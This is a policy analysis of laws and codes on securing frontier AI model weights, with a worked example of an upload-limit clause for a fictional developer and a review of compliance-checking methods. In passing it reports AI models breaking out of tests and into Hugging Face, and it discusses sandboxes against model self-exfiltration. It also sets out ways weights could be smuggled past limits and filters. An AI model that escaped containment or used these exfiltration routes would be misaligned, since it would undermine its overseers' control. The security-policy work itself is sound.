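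The Act requires the protection itself to be adequate, so a provider can't comply just by publishing its practices and following them. But the Act doesn't say which attackers the protection must stop, and it names no security standard. A regulator could argue that a model able to help build biological weapons needs protection against state attackers. A developer could reply that protection can be adequate even if it fails against an attacker that no company can yet stop. Both positions are plausible until the Commission or a court decides.

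*Recital 115* of the EU AI Act says providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. "Algorithms" might include secret training methods, but the Act's binding text protects only the model and its infrastructure. The Act therefore covers algorithmic secrets only partly, if at all.

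The Act may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer that kept its best model for its own AI research might argue that the Act doesn't apply. The state laws don't have this gap, because their frameworks also cover models used only internally.

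Inadequate safeguards can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If Larkfield had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million. Unlike a $1 million fine, a fine that large could change a decision about whether to spend $50 million on a safeguard.

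### The Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still provide adequate protection and show in some other way that it does.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its safeguards should stop. The goal must include outsiders not backed by a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must account for the model's current and expected capabilities. The chapter doesn't explicitly list states. A developer that expects a state to attack should include it, but the developer makes that judgment first, and the AI Office can only challenge it afterward.

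Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. This complies with the Code only if the Code allows a security goal to cover just some insiders.

An appendix lists safeguards that signatories must have or replace with something that achieves the same objective. The main ones for weights are:

- a secure registry of every device and location where weights are stored
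- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and transit, with at least 256-bit security
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- a review at least every six months of which people and software can access the weights
- limits on how much data the interfaces to the weights can send out
- background checks on people who have or might obtain access
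- sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out

This is much more specific than anything in the state laws. The registry would help prevent Larkfield's earlier mistake of leaving its training cluster out of scope, because it must cover every stored copy. The list combines safeguards from several of RAND's levels, including background checks from SL3 and confidential computing from SL4. But it doesn't include two-person approval or an isolated network, so a developer could implement every safeguard on it and still let one authorized employee copy the weights to a company machine.

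Developers may use alternatives. If Larkfield's older chips don't support confidential computing, for example, it could keep them in a locked hall with few network connections, provided it can justify why this protects the weights equally well while the chips are using them. It would be hard to show equal protection against a corrupt administrator, who may already have access to the hall.

Signatories must explain such choices in a report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. They must also state the Security Goal, describe all their security measures, and explain how far those measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. European officials can therefore see details that a developer could leave out of its public framework in California. However, the Code does not require companies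 to reach any of RAND's security levels.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. This mostly makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. However, a closed model might be worse than an open one at programming and conversation but better at designing viruses, and the Code doesn't specify which capabilities determine whether it is exempt. The exemption should probably depend on the dangerous capabilities rather than an average across all tasks.

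The Code and SB 53 overlap enough that a developer can cover both in one document. METR (2025) published framework text and marked which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. It interprets the Code as requiring the framework to describe how the company will meet the security commitment. A developer that copied this description into its California framework would have to follow it under California law too, and the state's attorney general could enforce it.

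### The Commission's requests in August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and first used it later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent some providers formal requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The security questions concerned protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. Separate requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

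The Commission didn't publicly name the companies that received the security questions, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents.

A request requires a provider to produce documents that show compliance, even if the Commission doesn't suspect a violation. The Commission can impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission could also compare the answers from several leading developers to help it work out what "adequate" security means. If all of these developers' security is near SL3, the Commission will have to decide whether common practice is good enough.

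### Federal law in the United States

Federal law doesn't impose a general duty on developers to secure their weights. The closest provision is section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, drawing on existing schemes such as CMMC. The framework must address theft, tampering and insider threats. It also covers both model weights and the methods and algorithms used to develop a system. No other American provision discussed here clearly covers algorithmic secrets.

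A developer has no duty under section 1513 until the department puts the requirements into a contract that the developer signs. As with CMMC, the requirements don't apply to a company that doesn't sell to the military. The section could still have a wider effect, because a developer that has secured a cluster for one customer may find it cheaper to secure its other clusters the same way than to run two security systems.

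The federal government came closer to regulating weights directly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule would have required licenses for many exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it set security conditions for data centers abroad that stored them. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have done little to protect weights stored in the United States from theft.

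The current administration has chosen a voluntary approach. Its June 2026 executive order on frontier models rules out mandatory licensing, so officials can't make permission to train or release a model depend on the security of its weights. According to Crowell & Moring, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers.

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. In all three states, a developer can follow an approved federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. The engrossed Illinois bill also allows a developer to follow an approved federal law instead of the whole act, if that law includes equivalent audits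 and addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

A federal law modeled on SB 53 would require developers nationwide to describe their security practices and follow them, but it would not set a minimum level of protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. Agencies could use that power to set the minimum level of weight security that the state laws lack.

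### The duties compared

Leaving aside the withdrawn export rule and the voluntary executive order, the main provisions compare as follows.

| Law or code | Who is covered | Assets | Attackers | Standard named | Security duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Unreleased weights; not algorithmic secrets | Internal or external parties | None | Describe and follow | January 1, 2026 |
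| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Internal or external parties | None | Describe in detail and follow | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (dates from the engrossed bill) | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | Internal or external parties | None | Describe and follow | January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model and physical infrastructure; algorithms only in a recital | Not specified | None | Reach an "adequate" level | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
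| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | Mainly weights; algorithmic secrets only indirectly | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the provider expects | RAND's 2024 study, as an example | Meet its own Security Goal with the listed safeguards or equivalents | On signing |
| Section 1513 | Defense Department contractors that supply AI | Weights, methods and algorithms | Include insiders; details left to the department | Existing schemes such as CMMC, as a basis | Reach the level set in the contract | When a contract includes it |

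## How to write an enforceable security requirement

Current AI laws offer little to copy for a legislator who wants to set a minimum level of security for model weights. They let developers describe their own practices or leave them to work out what "adequate" means. Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and payment systems have been writing security requirements for decades, and their rules are more useful models.

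### Four kinds of requirement

Mitch and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds: prescriptive, outcome-based, risk-informed and hybrid.

Contractors that handle classified information follow prescriptive rules, which specify safeguards in detail. One security manager said in an interview that this detail made the rules easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies complete the checklist and assume they are secure.

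The payment card industry's standard is also prescriptive. For example, it requires companies to install critical software patches within a month. This works because shops, banks and payment processors handle the same kind of data on similar systems. A company that can't meet a requirement may use an alternative safeguard, called a compensating control. A shop whose old checkout computer can't run the patched software might disconnect it from everything except the payment line. The shop must document why it can't comply and show that the alternative achieves the same objective, and it can't count a safeguard that the standard already requires. A rule for model weights would need this last condition too, or a developer could excuse missing encryption by pointing to access controls it had to have anyway.

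High-risk chemical facilities had to meet 18 outcome-based standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each facility assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which the government reviewed. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could secure that building instead of fencing an open campus. But reviewers can disagree about how much security is enough to "deter theft", and they need time and expertise to judge each plan.

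Risk-informed rules require more from organizations that face greater risks. US health privacy rules, for example, make medical providers assess their own risks, which small practices have found difficult. Frontier developers have the staff to do these assessments, but they may leave out harm to people outside the company.

Hybrid rules combine these approaches. The chemical program applied only to facilities with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, which is a risk-informed test, and then set outcomes for them. All four kinds can fail to protect weights:

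| Kind | Possible rule for weights | How a developer could comply and still lose them |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Encrypt every stored checkpoint with a 256-bit key | A thief steals the key |
| Outcome-based | Prevent any one person from removing a full copy | Two people collude |
| Risk-informed | Protect each model in proportion to the harm its theft could cause | The developer underestimates the harm |
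| Hybrid | For models above a size threshold, encrypt every checkpoint and prevent any one person from removing a copy | A smaller model turns out to be dangerous |

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which kind of requirement produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies are protected. A hybrid of fixed rules and flexible requirements still seems the best fit for frontier AI. Fixed rules can cover basics such as encryption, but developers need flexibility where nobody yet knows the best method. Reviewing individual plans is a lot of work when a program covers thousands of sites, but it should be manageable for frontier AI because there are probably no more than a few dozen developers.

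### Writing the attacker into law

A duty to prevent theft is vague unless the law specifies which attackers the developer must stop. US nuclear rules do this with a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one in its regulations since 1979 and revises it as threats change. Plants must provide "high assurance", but not certainty, that they can defend against these attackers.

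World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* describes the attackers in the updated regulations as well trained, dedicated and "willing to kill or be killed". The regulations cover attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air. The NRC covered aircraft in a separate 2009 rule, which requires reactors to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

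Once the regulations define the attacker, other provisions can refer to the definition. For example, one federal provision covers threats "up to and including the design-basis threat of radiological sabotage" (eCFR). If the NRC added armed drones to the definition, it wouldn't have to rewrite each provision that uses it. The NRC also defines separate threats for sabotage and for theft of nuclear material, and NRC (2005) applies the theft definition only to certain fuel facilities. An AI law could likewise define one attacker who wants to steal weights and another who wants to tamper with them.

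A design basis threat for model weights might be 30 skilled people who work for a year, have help from one employee with administrator rights, and know of two software flaws that the vendor doesn't. These numbers are invented, but a developer could design defenses against such an attacker, and a hired team could imitate much of its attack to test them. A duty to stop "sophisticated actors" tells a developer much less about what to defend against.

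The nuclear precedent has an important limit for AI, because a separate NRC rule exempts plants from having measures specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The rationale is that defending against other countries is the government's job. But foreign governments are the main reason to legally require developers to protect model weights. Legislators would have to decide how much of that defense a private company should provide, and they shouldn't demand high assurance against a top-priority state operation while no developer can achieve it. They could start by requiring defense against a weaker attacker and schedule a requirement for a stronger one later.

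### The parts of a testable requirement

California requires large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". A drafter has to make at least eight decisions to turn that phrase into a duty an inspector can check. The example below limits how much data can leave the systems where Larkfield, the fictional developer, trains and stores its models.

| Part | Question for the drafter | Answer in the example |
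|---|---|---|
| Asset | What must the developer protect? | Weights and checkpoints on training and storage systems |
| Trigger | When does the duty begin? | When a training run starts that the developer expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations |
| Attacker | Whom must the safeguard stop? | An outsider who controls every server in the cluster |
| Safeguard | What must the developer do? | Limit outgoing data with hardware those servers can't reconfigure |
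| Measurable parameter | How much is enough? | At most 10 GB in any 24 hours, over all connections combined |
| Evidence | How can the developer show it? | A list of all outside connections, logs from the limiting devices, and a quarterly test with a dummy file |
| Exception | When may the developer deviate? | For a named transfer that two people from different departments approve and record |
| Review date | When does someone reconsider the rule? | Every year, with the old limit in force until a new one replaces it |

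The resulting clause might read: "A developer shall limit data leaving its training and storage systems to a total of 10 gigabytes in any 24 hours, using hardware that those systems cannot reconfigure." Definitions and the other parts would follow.

The word "total" matters because a thief could send 200 GB a day if Larkfield had 20 outside connections and the limit applied to each separately.

A parameter can be a technical standard as well as a limit on data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, recommends AES-256 encryption for stored weights and version 1.2 or later of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting internet traffic. An inspector can check both. Minimum versions go out of date, which is one reason to set a review date.

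A rule should stay in force while it is being reviewed. When the chemical program's legal authority lapsed in 2023, the government could no longer enforce the program's 18 standards. The government had also gone more than a decade without updating the program's cybersecurity guidance.

### How long a thief would need

If Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters and stores each in 2 bytes, the weights take up 2 TB. A thief who uses the whole daily allowance needs 200 days to copy them if the allowance is 10 GB, or 20 days if it is 100 GB.

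The thief may be able to compress the weights first. At a quarter of their original size, they would take 50 days to steal at 10 GB a day. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is only a tenth of the original size, which would take 20 days. Compression designed for theft might shorten this further.

In general, the theft takes cS/B days, where S is the size of the weights, c is the fraction left after compression and B is the daily limit. A legislator can choose how long a theft should take and calculate the limit from that. To make a theft take 200 days even if the thief compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, Larkfield's limit would have to be 1 GB a day. The limit would be better written as a share of the weights' size, in this case one two-thousandth a day, because a fixed limit protects smaller models less. At 10 GB a day, a model a fifth the size of Larkfield's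 would take only 40 days to copy in full.

Upload limits are relatively simple to enforce, according to Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures already include them, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes.

Ten gigabytes is about 1.6 billion words of plain text, so a training cluster could probably send out its ordinary logs and test results within the limit. But moving the finished model to the servers that run it for customers would take 200 days. Larkfield would have to use the exception for that transfer, which would make the people who can approve exceptions obvious targets for anyone who wants the weights.

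The clause excludes the servers that customers use because they have to send out much more data. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A limit high enough to let all of that text through a single connection would also let Larkfield's 2 TB of weights out in two days. A commenter on the post estimated that each data center may produce 1 to 10 TB a day, roughly the size of the weights it runs.

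One remedy is to compress the text before it reaches the limit, which allows a lower limit. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a language model check how predictable the outgoing text is. Ordinary answers are fairly predictable, while weights look almost random. The filter would let ordinary text through and allow only 1 GB a day of everything else, so copying 2 TB without compression would take 2,000 days. A thief could disguise weights as ordinary sentences, but each sentence would carry less stolen data. The filter would have to run on a separate machine, since an intruder who controlled the servers could otherwise turn it off.

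### What an outbound limit doesn't stop

Karvonen's calculation assumes perfect physical security. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, so someone who can copy the weights onto one and walk out doesn't have to wait 200 days. So Larkfield also needs rules on who can attach storage devices, what happens to discarded drives, and whether guards search people on the way out.

An insider might be able to raise the limit or approve a false exception. Requiring two people to approve helps, but not if both report to a manager who is involved in the theft. For any change, the clause could require a key held outside the engineering department and an immediate alert to someone who can't approve exceptions. The supplier of the limiting device could also be an accomplice, and Larkfield could reduce that risk by placing devices from two suppliers in series.

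A patient thief can also stay within the limit. The clause doesn't require Larkfield to investigate even if 10 GB of unexplained traffic leaves every day for seven months, so it needs a separate duty to account for outgoing data. Without that duty, the limit delays the theft, but nobody uses the delay to detect it. The clause also gives algorithmic secrets almost no protection.

Despite these omissions, the clause closes one route well. A single requirement meant to close every route would be as vague as the phrase the clause replaced.

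### Referring to an outside standard

A statute can't contain hundreds of technical controls, so legislators usually refer to a document that does. They can name a fixed edition, adopt whatever edition is current, or let an agency set the standard.

If a law cites a **fixed edition** of a standard, everyone knows which text applies, and only the legislature can change it. But the standard stays the same until lawmakers act, even if attackers find a way around it. Federal agencies face similar limits when their regulations incorporate an outside document. Only the approved edition is binding, and the document must be reasonably available to the people it affects. These limits are partly why defense contractors still follow the previous edition of SP 800-171.

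A law that refers to a standard "as amended" stays up to date, but it gives whoever writes the standard power over companies that never agreed to it. Courts in several states have struck down laws that automatically adopted a private body's future revisions. At the federal level, private groups can help write rules as long as a government body keeps the final say. Requiring the current edition of a NIST standard is safer than requiring the current edition of an ISO standard because NIST is a government agency.

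However, NIST usually writes voluntary guidance. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors relying on NIST because its standards are flexible, frequently updated and less prescriptive than ordinary regulation. But a law that made NIST guidance binding would also have to set any values the document leaves blank, or developers could choose lenient ones. NIST might also revise its guidance more cautiously if each change created new legal duties.

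The legislature can state the goal and give an agency the power to write the detailed standard and update it. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) argues that Congress should put durable principles in the statute and leave the technical work to NIST, because Congress can't write technical requirements fast enough. Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline would also have NIST develop standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In the electricity industry, by contrast, an industry body drafts the standards, and a federal regulator makes them binding by approving them.

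Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle", such as protecting weights against a defined attacker at reasonable cost. It should also explicitly authorize the agency to set numerical limits and minimum safeguards. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so a general power to "promote AI security" might not support a limit on outgoing data.

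A law can also make compliance with a standard sufficient but not compulsory. A developer that meets the named standard is presumed to satisfy the law, and one that doesn't must prove that its own approach is as good. The EU does this for many products. This arrangement avoids handing lawmaking power to a private body, though regulators must still be able to judge the alternatives.

### The cost of delay

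After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC strengthened its design basis threat through orders to existing license holders in April 2003. It proposed a general rule in November 2005, and the final version is dated March 19, 2007, almost four years after the orders (*Design Basis Threat*, Federal Register, 2007). If an agency had begun a similar rule when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and taken as long, the rule would still be unfinished today.

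The delay did less damage than it might have, because the orders already bound existing plants. An AI agency could be given a similar power to issue temporary requirements while it consults on permanent ones. The temporary requirements should stay in force until the permanent ones replace them, and companies should be able to challenge them in court.

A statute can also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November bill under which the National Security Agency would examine powerful models before release. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. That default protects companies from a slow agency, but a similar one for weight security would leave the weights unprotected. Congress could instead name a fallback, such as RAND's published SL3 controls,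 that takes effect if the agency hasn't adopted its own standard within a year.

### Compute, capability and deadlines

Legislators also have to decide which models a requirement covers. Most current laws base this on the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so Larkfield would know from the first day that its model will be covered.

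A computing threshold weakens as training methods improve. At the rate RAND reports for 2012 to 2023, a developer could match the model two years later with an eighth of the computation, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations despite being just as capable.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls capabilities the "key driver of risk" and wants policies based on them. A trigger based on tests, such as whether a model can help design a biological weapon, comes closer to what the public cares about. But the developer can run the tests only when at least part of the training is done, and by then a thief may already have a valuable checkpoint. A developer that wants to avoid the duty also has a reason to test badly. (An inspector can weigh a tank of chlorine more easily than a model's skill in biology.)

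A computing threshold and capability tests work better together. A rule could require basic protection and capability tests from the start of any training run above the threshold, then stronger protection if the tests reveal dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing viruses. The agency would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. It should also be able to apply the rule to a smaller model that does unexpectedly well on the tests.

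In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests a third trigger. Congress could require companies to fix the theft of weights before they keep training more powerful models. This would be a strong incentive because delaying the next model would cost a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine. But the law would have to define "fix". If it meant being able to stop a leading state's top-priority operation, no developer could comply and the requirement would amount to a ban on training.

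Different safeguards also need different deadlines. Larkfield could list every copy of its weights within three months and put most SL3 controls in place within a year. Shielded buildings and new chips take much longer. For these, the law could apply only to construction started or purchase contracts signed after a given date, so that developers don't have to rebuild finished data centers.

A single deadline in 2031 would be risky because a developer might do nothing until 2030 and then claim that compliance was impossible. The law should set milestones, such as an approved design in 2027 and a signed building contract in 2028, and require temporary safeguards. For example, Larkfield might keep its most sensitive model in a smaller isolated cluster until the new building is ready.

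### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its rules but keeps some of its guidance confidential. Its *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists a guide on plants' contingency plans that isn't public because it contains protected security information. A law on model weights could likewise have a public core and a confidential annex.

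The public core should state who is covered, which assets they must protect, the general type of attacker they must defend against, the main safeguards, and the penalties. Voters and customers need this information to judge how much the law demands. The annex could hold details that would help a thief, such as which traffic patterns set off an alarm, how many attackers the design assumes, or where companies place decoys.

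The limit on outgoing data could probably be public, because a thief who knows that it is 10 GB a day still needs 200 days for a full copy. Publishing the alarm threshold, however, would let a thief stay below it. The annex is therefore best kept for safeguards that would stop working if an attacker read about them.

Companies must be able to read every duty imposed on them, so there would need to be a procedure for sharing the annex with their security staff. Legislators and some independent experts should see it too. If only the agency and the developers could read it, they might gradually agree on numbers that are easy to meet without anyone else noticing.

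### Established practices or rules specific to AI

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants lawmakers to base AI security rules on established practices. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that new laws should focus on risks that incidents have already demonstrated and close gaps in existing law. Its main example is the attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research. It says longstanding practices, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented the attack or limited the damage. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) adds that developers didn't notice most of this year's incidents until long afterward because their monitoring was inadequate.

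These practices apply to any technology, so inspectors already know how to check many of them, and the rules don't become obsolete when developers change how they build models. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar makes a related argument for starting from the harms AI can cause instead of writing separate rules for particular technologies. For example, a duty to protect "any digital asset whose theft could cause catastrophic harm" would cover weights, training methods and whatever replaces them.

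Others want standards written for advanced AI. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other groups asked Congress to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers and for companies that run models. It cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. (OpenAI can afford to comply more easily than a small rival, so it isn't a neutral witness.)

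EFF is probably right about the summer's incidents, but they involved AI systems getting out during tests, which is a different problem from a spy service trying to get in. The failures that become public are also likely to be the crude ones. So although the incidents are good evidence that developers neglect the basics, they only weakly support the claim that the basics would be enough to protect weights from a state.

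In practice, the two approaches overlap considerably. Limiting outgoing data is an established practice, and only the number in Larkfield's clause depends on model size. A statute could state the duty in general terms and let an agency set the number. The approaches differ mainly on safeguards that have no established version to adopt, such as encrypting weights while thousands of chips are using them. EFF's focus on demonstrated risks would probably mean requiring these safeguards only after an irreversible theft.

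## How compliance can be checked

To judge whether developers follow security rules, a regulator can accept a company's word, read its documents, inspect its sites, monitor its systems continuously, or hire people to try to break into them. Mitch and colleagues found that many of the security regimes they studied combine several of these methods, partly because no regulator has the resources to inspect everyone it regulates.

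### Five ways to check one rule

Suppose a law requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights. A regulator could check whether Larkfield, the fictional developer, complies in these ways:

| Method | What the checker sees | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | An executive's signed statement | Violations the executive hides or doesn't know about | A few hours of staff time |
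| Document audit | The written policy and a sample of approval records | Copies that nobody recorded | Auditors' fees and weeks of preparation |
| Inspection | The real system, for example while an engineer tries to copy a checkpoint alone | Changes after the inspector leaves | Trained inspectors and interruptions to work |
| Continuous monitoring | Every approval record as the system creates it | Unconnected machines and records an administrator has altered | Software, and staff to investigate alerts |
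| Adversarial testing | Whether a hired team can get a dummy file out | Routes the team didn't try or lacked the skill to use | Months of scarce experts' time |

Document audits are better at catching frequent violations than rare ones. If Larkfield made 1,000 copies last year and ten had only one approver, an auditor who checks 25 records at random has a 78 percent chance of missing all ten. Monitoring software that reads every record would find them, but only if the copies were logged.

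Regulators often use the cheaper methods to decide where to use the expensive ones. The NRC, for example, makes nuclear plants report performance data and security events, then sends inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems, according to Mitch and colleagues. Their strictest regulatory model for AI also includes reports from whistleblowers. An employee may know that researchers share a password to get around the two-person rule, which an outsider might never discover.

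### What auditors found after years of self-assessment

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, doctors and insurers to assess and reduce the risks to patients' electronic records. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relied mainly on the organizations' own assessments. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes what auditors found at 166 organizations, which they chose at random from a range of types and sizes.

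The auditors examined security at 63 of them. Only 14 percent had substantially met their duty to analyze risks, and 94 percent had failed to manage their risks adequately. Some sent irrelevant documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template manuals with no evidence that they had adapted or used them.

The audits reviewed documents and gave organizations ten business days to respond, so they measured what organizations could prove on paper. Of the 56 that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request, so some may have had better security than their ratings suggest. But the auditors also found encryption plans that nobody had carried out, which they would probably have missed if they had relied on signed statements.

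The evidence on defense contractors is more limited but supports the same conclusion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found that contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met SP 800-171 before awarding contracts. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed nine of them. They found problems including weaknesses in multifactor authentication, passwords, removable media and physical security. The sample wasn't statistical, so the results can't show how common these problems were among the other contractors.

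The auditors didn't assess the other 17, either because the contract had expired or because the contractor kept no controlled information on its own systems. The Defense Department didn't know which contractors held such information. An AI regulator would have the same problem without a list of every system that holds weights.

Mitch and colleagues say the audit's findings led the department to require outside assessments for many contractors under the CMMC scheme. The two cases are a good argument against relying on self-attestation alone for model weights, since many of these organizations missed basic safeguards despite a legal duty. Frontier developers have far more expertise than a small medical practice, so they would probably do better on the basics, but they also have more to gain from overstating their security, because an honest answer could delay a valuable model.

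### Scanners that certified flawed websites

Outside checks can also fail. Online shops that take payment cards need a quarterly scan by a company the card industry has approved. The company probes the shop's website over the internet and certifies it if it passes. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a shop with 35 types of security flaw that they could switch on and off, then paid six scanning services, which charged between $250 and $2,995 a year, to check it.

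All six approved scanners certified the test site while it still had major flaws. None detected its SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database. Some found a database that anyone on the internet could reach, which should have meant automatic failure, but certified the site anyway. Six of the site's 35 flaws, such as storing passwords insecurely, could not be seen from outside.

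Rahaman and colleagues tested 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They also cite the retailer Target, which lost the data of 40 million cards in 2013 despite its compliant status. Most small merchants never have an on-site audit, so the scan and a questionnaire are the only checks on them.

The shop pays the company that scans it, and both benefit when the shop passes quickly, which may explain some of these results. An AI regulator could guard against this by testing the auditors, much as the researchers did. It could build a small mock cluster with 20 known weaknesses, such as an unlogged copy of a checkpoint or an outside connection missing from the network map, and approve only auditors who find most of them.

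### When checkers run short of staff

HIPAA covers more than a million organizations. According to Mitch and colleagues, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and was down to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. Auditors checked 207 organizations in 2016 and 2017, including 41 contractors of health organizations. At that rate, an organization could expect an audit about once every 10,000 years.

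FedRAMP took so long to authorize cloud services that some federal agencies used ones it hadn't authorized. This left them with less assurance than a quicker, simpler check might have given them. A developer with a finished model waiting for approval would put even more pressure on a regulator to hurry.

An AI regulator could visit every developer each year because there would be so few of them. Hiring people who understand training clusters and know how states break into networks would be harder, because the developers want the same people and can pay them more.

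Mitch and colleagues caution that there is too little public data to determine which regime produces the best security. The audits found that many organizations broke the rules, but they did not measure whether organizations under stricter checks lose less data. The case for outside checks on weight security is therefore that they provide better information about compliance, and there is no proof yet that they reduce theft.

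### What a failed break-in proves

Adversarial testing comes closest to showing whether a thief could take the weights. Testers who manage to take them prove that a route exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that there is none.

If n independent tests each have the same chance p of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the highest p still reasonably consistent with n failures. It is the value at which the chance of n failures drops to 5 percent, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

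| Tests in a row that fail | 95 percent upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If five test attacks all fail, the regulator still can't rule out that an attack would succeed almost half the time. The true chance may be much lower, but the tests alone can't establish that. Other evidence, such as a good inspection, may give the regulator reason to think so.

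The forum participant mentioned earlier defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing a theft. To support that claim through testing alone, a developer would need 14 simulated thefts in a row to fail for 80 percent, and 29 for 90 percent. RAND's third grade of attacker has a budget of up to $1 million, so 29 tests at that grade could cost $29 million. Attackers at the top grade have budgets of up to $1 billion, so nobody could afford even a few tests at that level.

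The calculation also assumes the testers are as capable as the real attacker. If a foreign intelligence service knows of a flaw in the cluster's firmware and the testers don't, even 100 failed break-in attempts provide no evidence that this route is secure. The tests also aren't independent if the same team uses the same tools each time. If Larkfield rebuilds its network after the third test, the first three results apply only to the old network.

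Testers can partly make up for being less skilled than a state's attackers by starting inside the network. Larkfield could give them an employee's account or control of one server, as if an attacker had already broken in, so that they can test whether the remaining layers hold. This is probably the best use of a limited budget, because a state is likely to get past the first layer eventually. The testers should also try to send out small amounts of marked data over several weeks, since a real thief may stay under the limit on outgoing traffic for months.

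### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC stages mock attacks at each US nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A trained team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat. The team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, while the guards try to stop it. Both sides use weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, and NRC inspectors watch.

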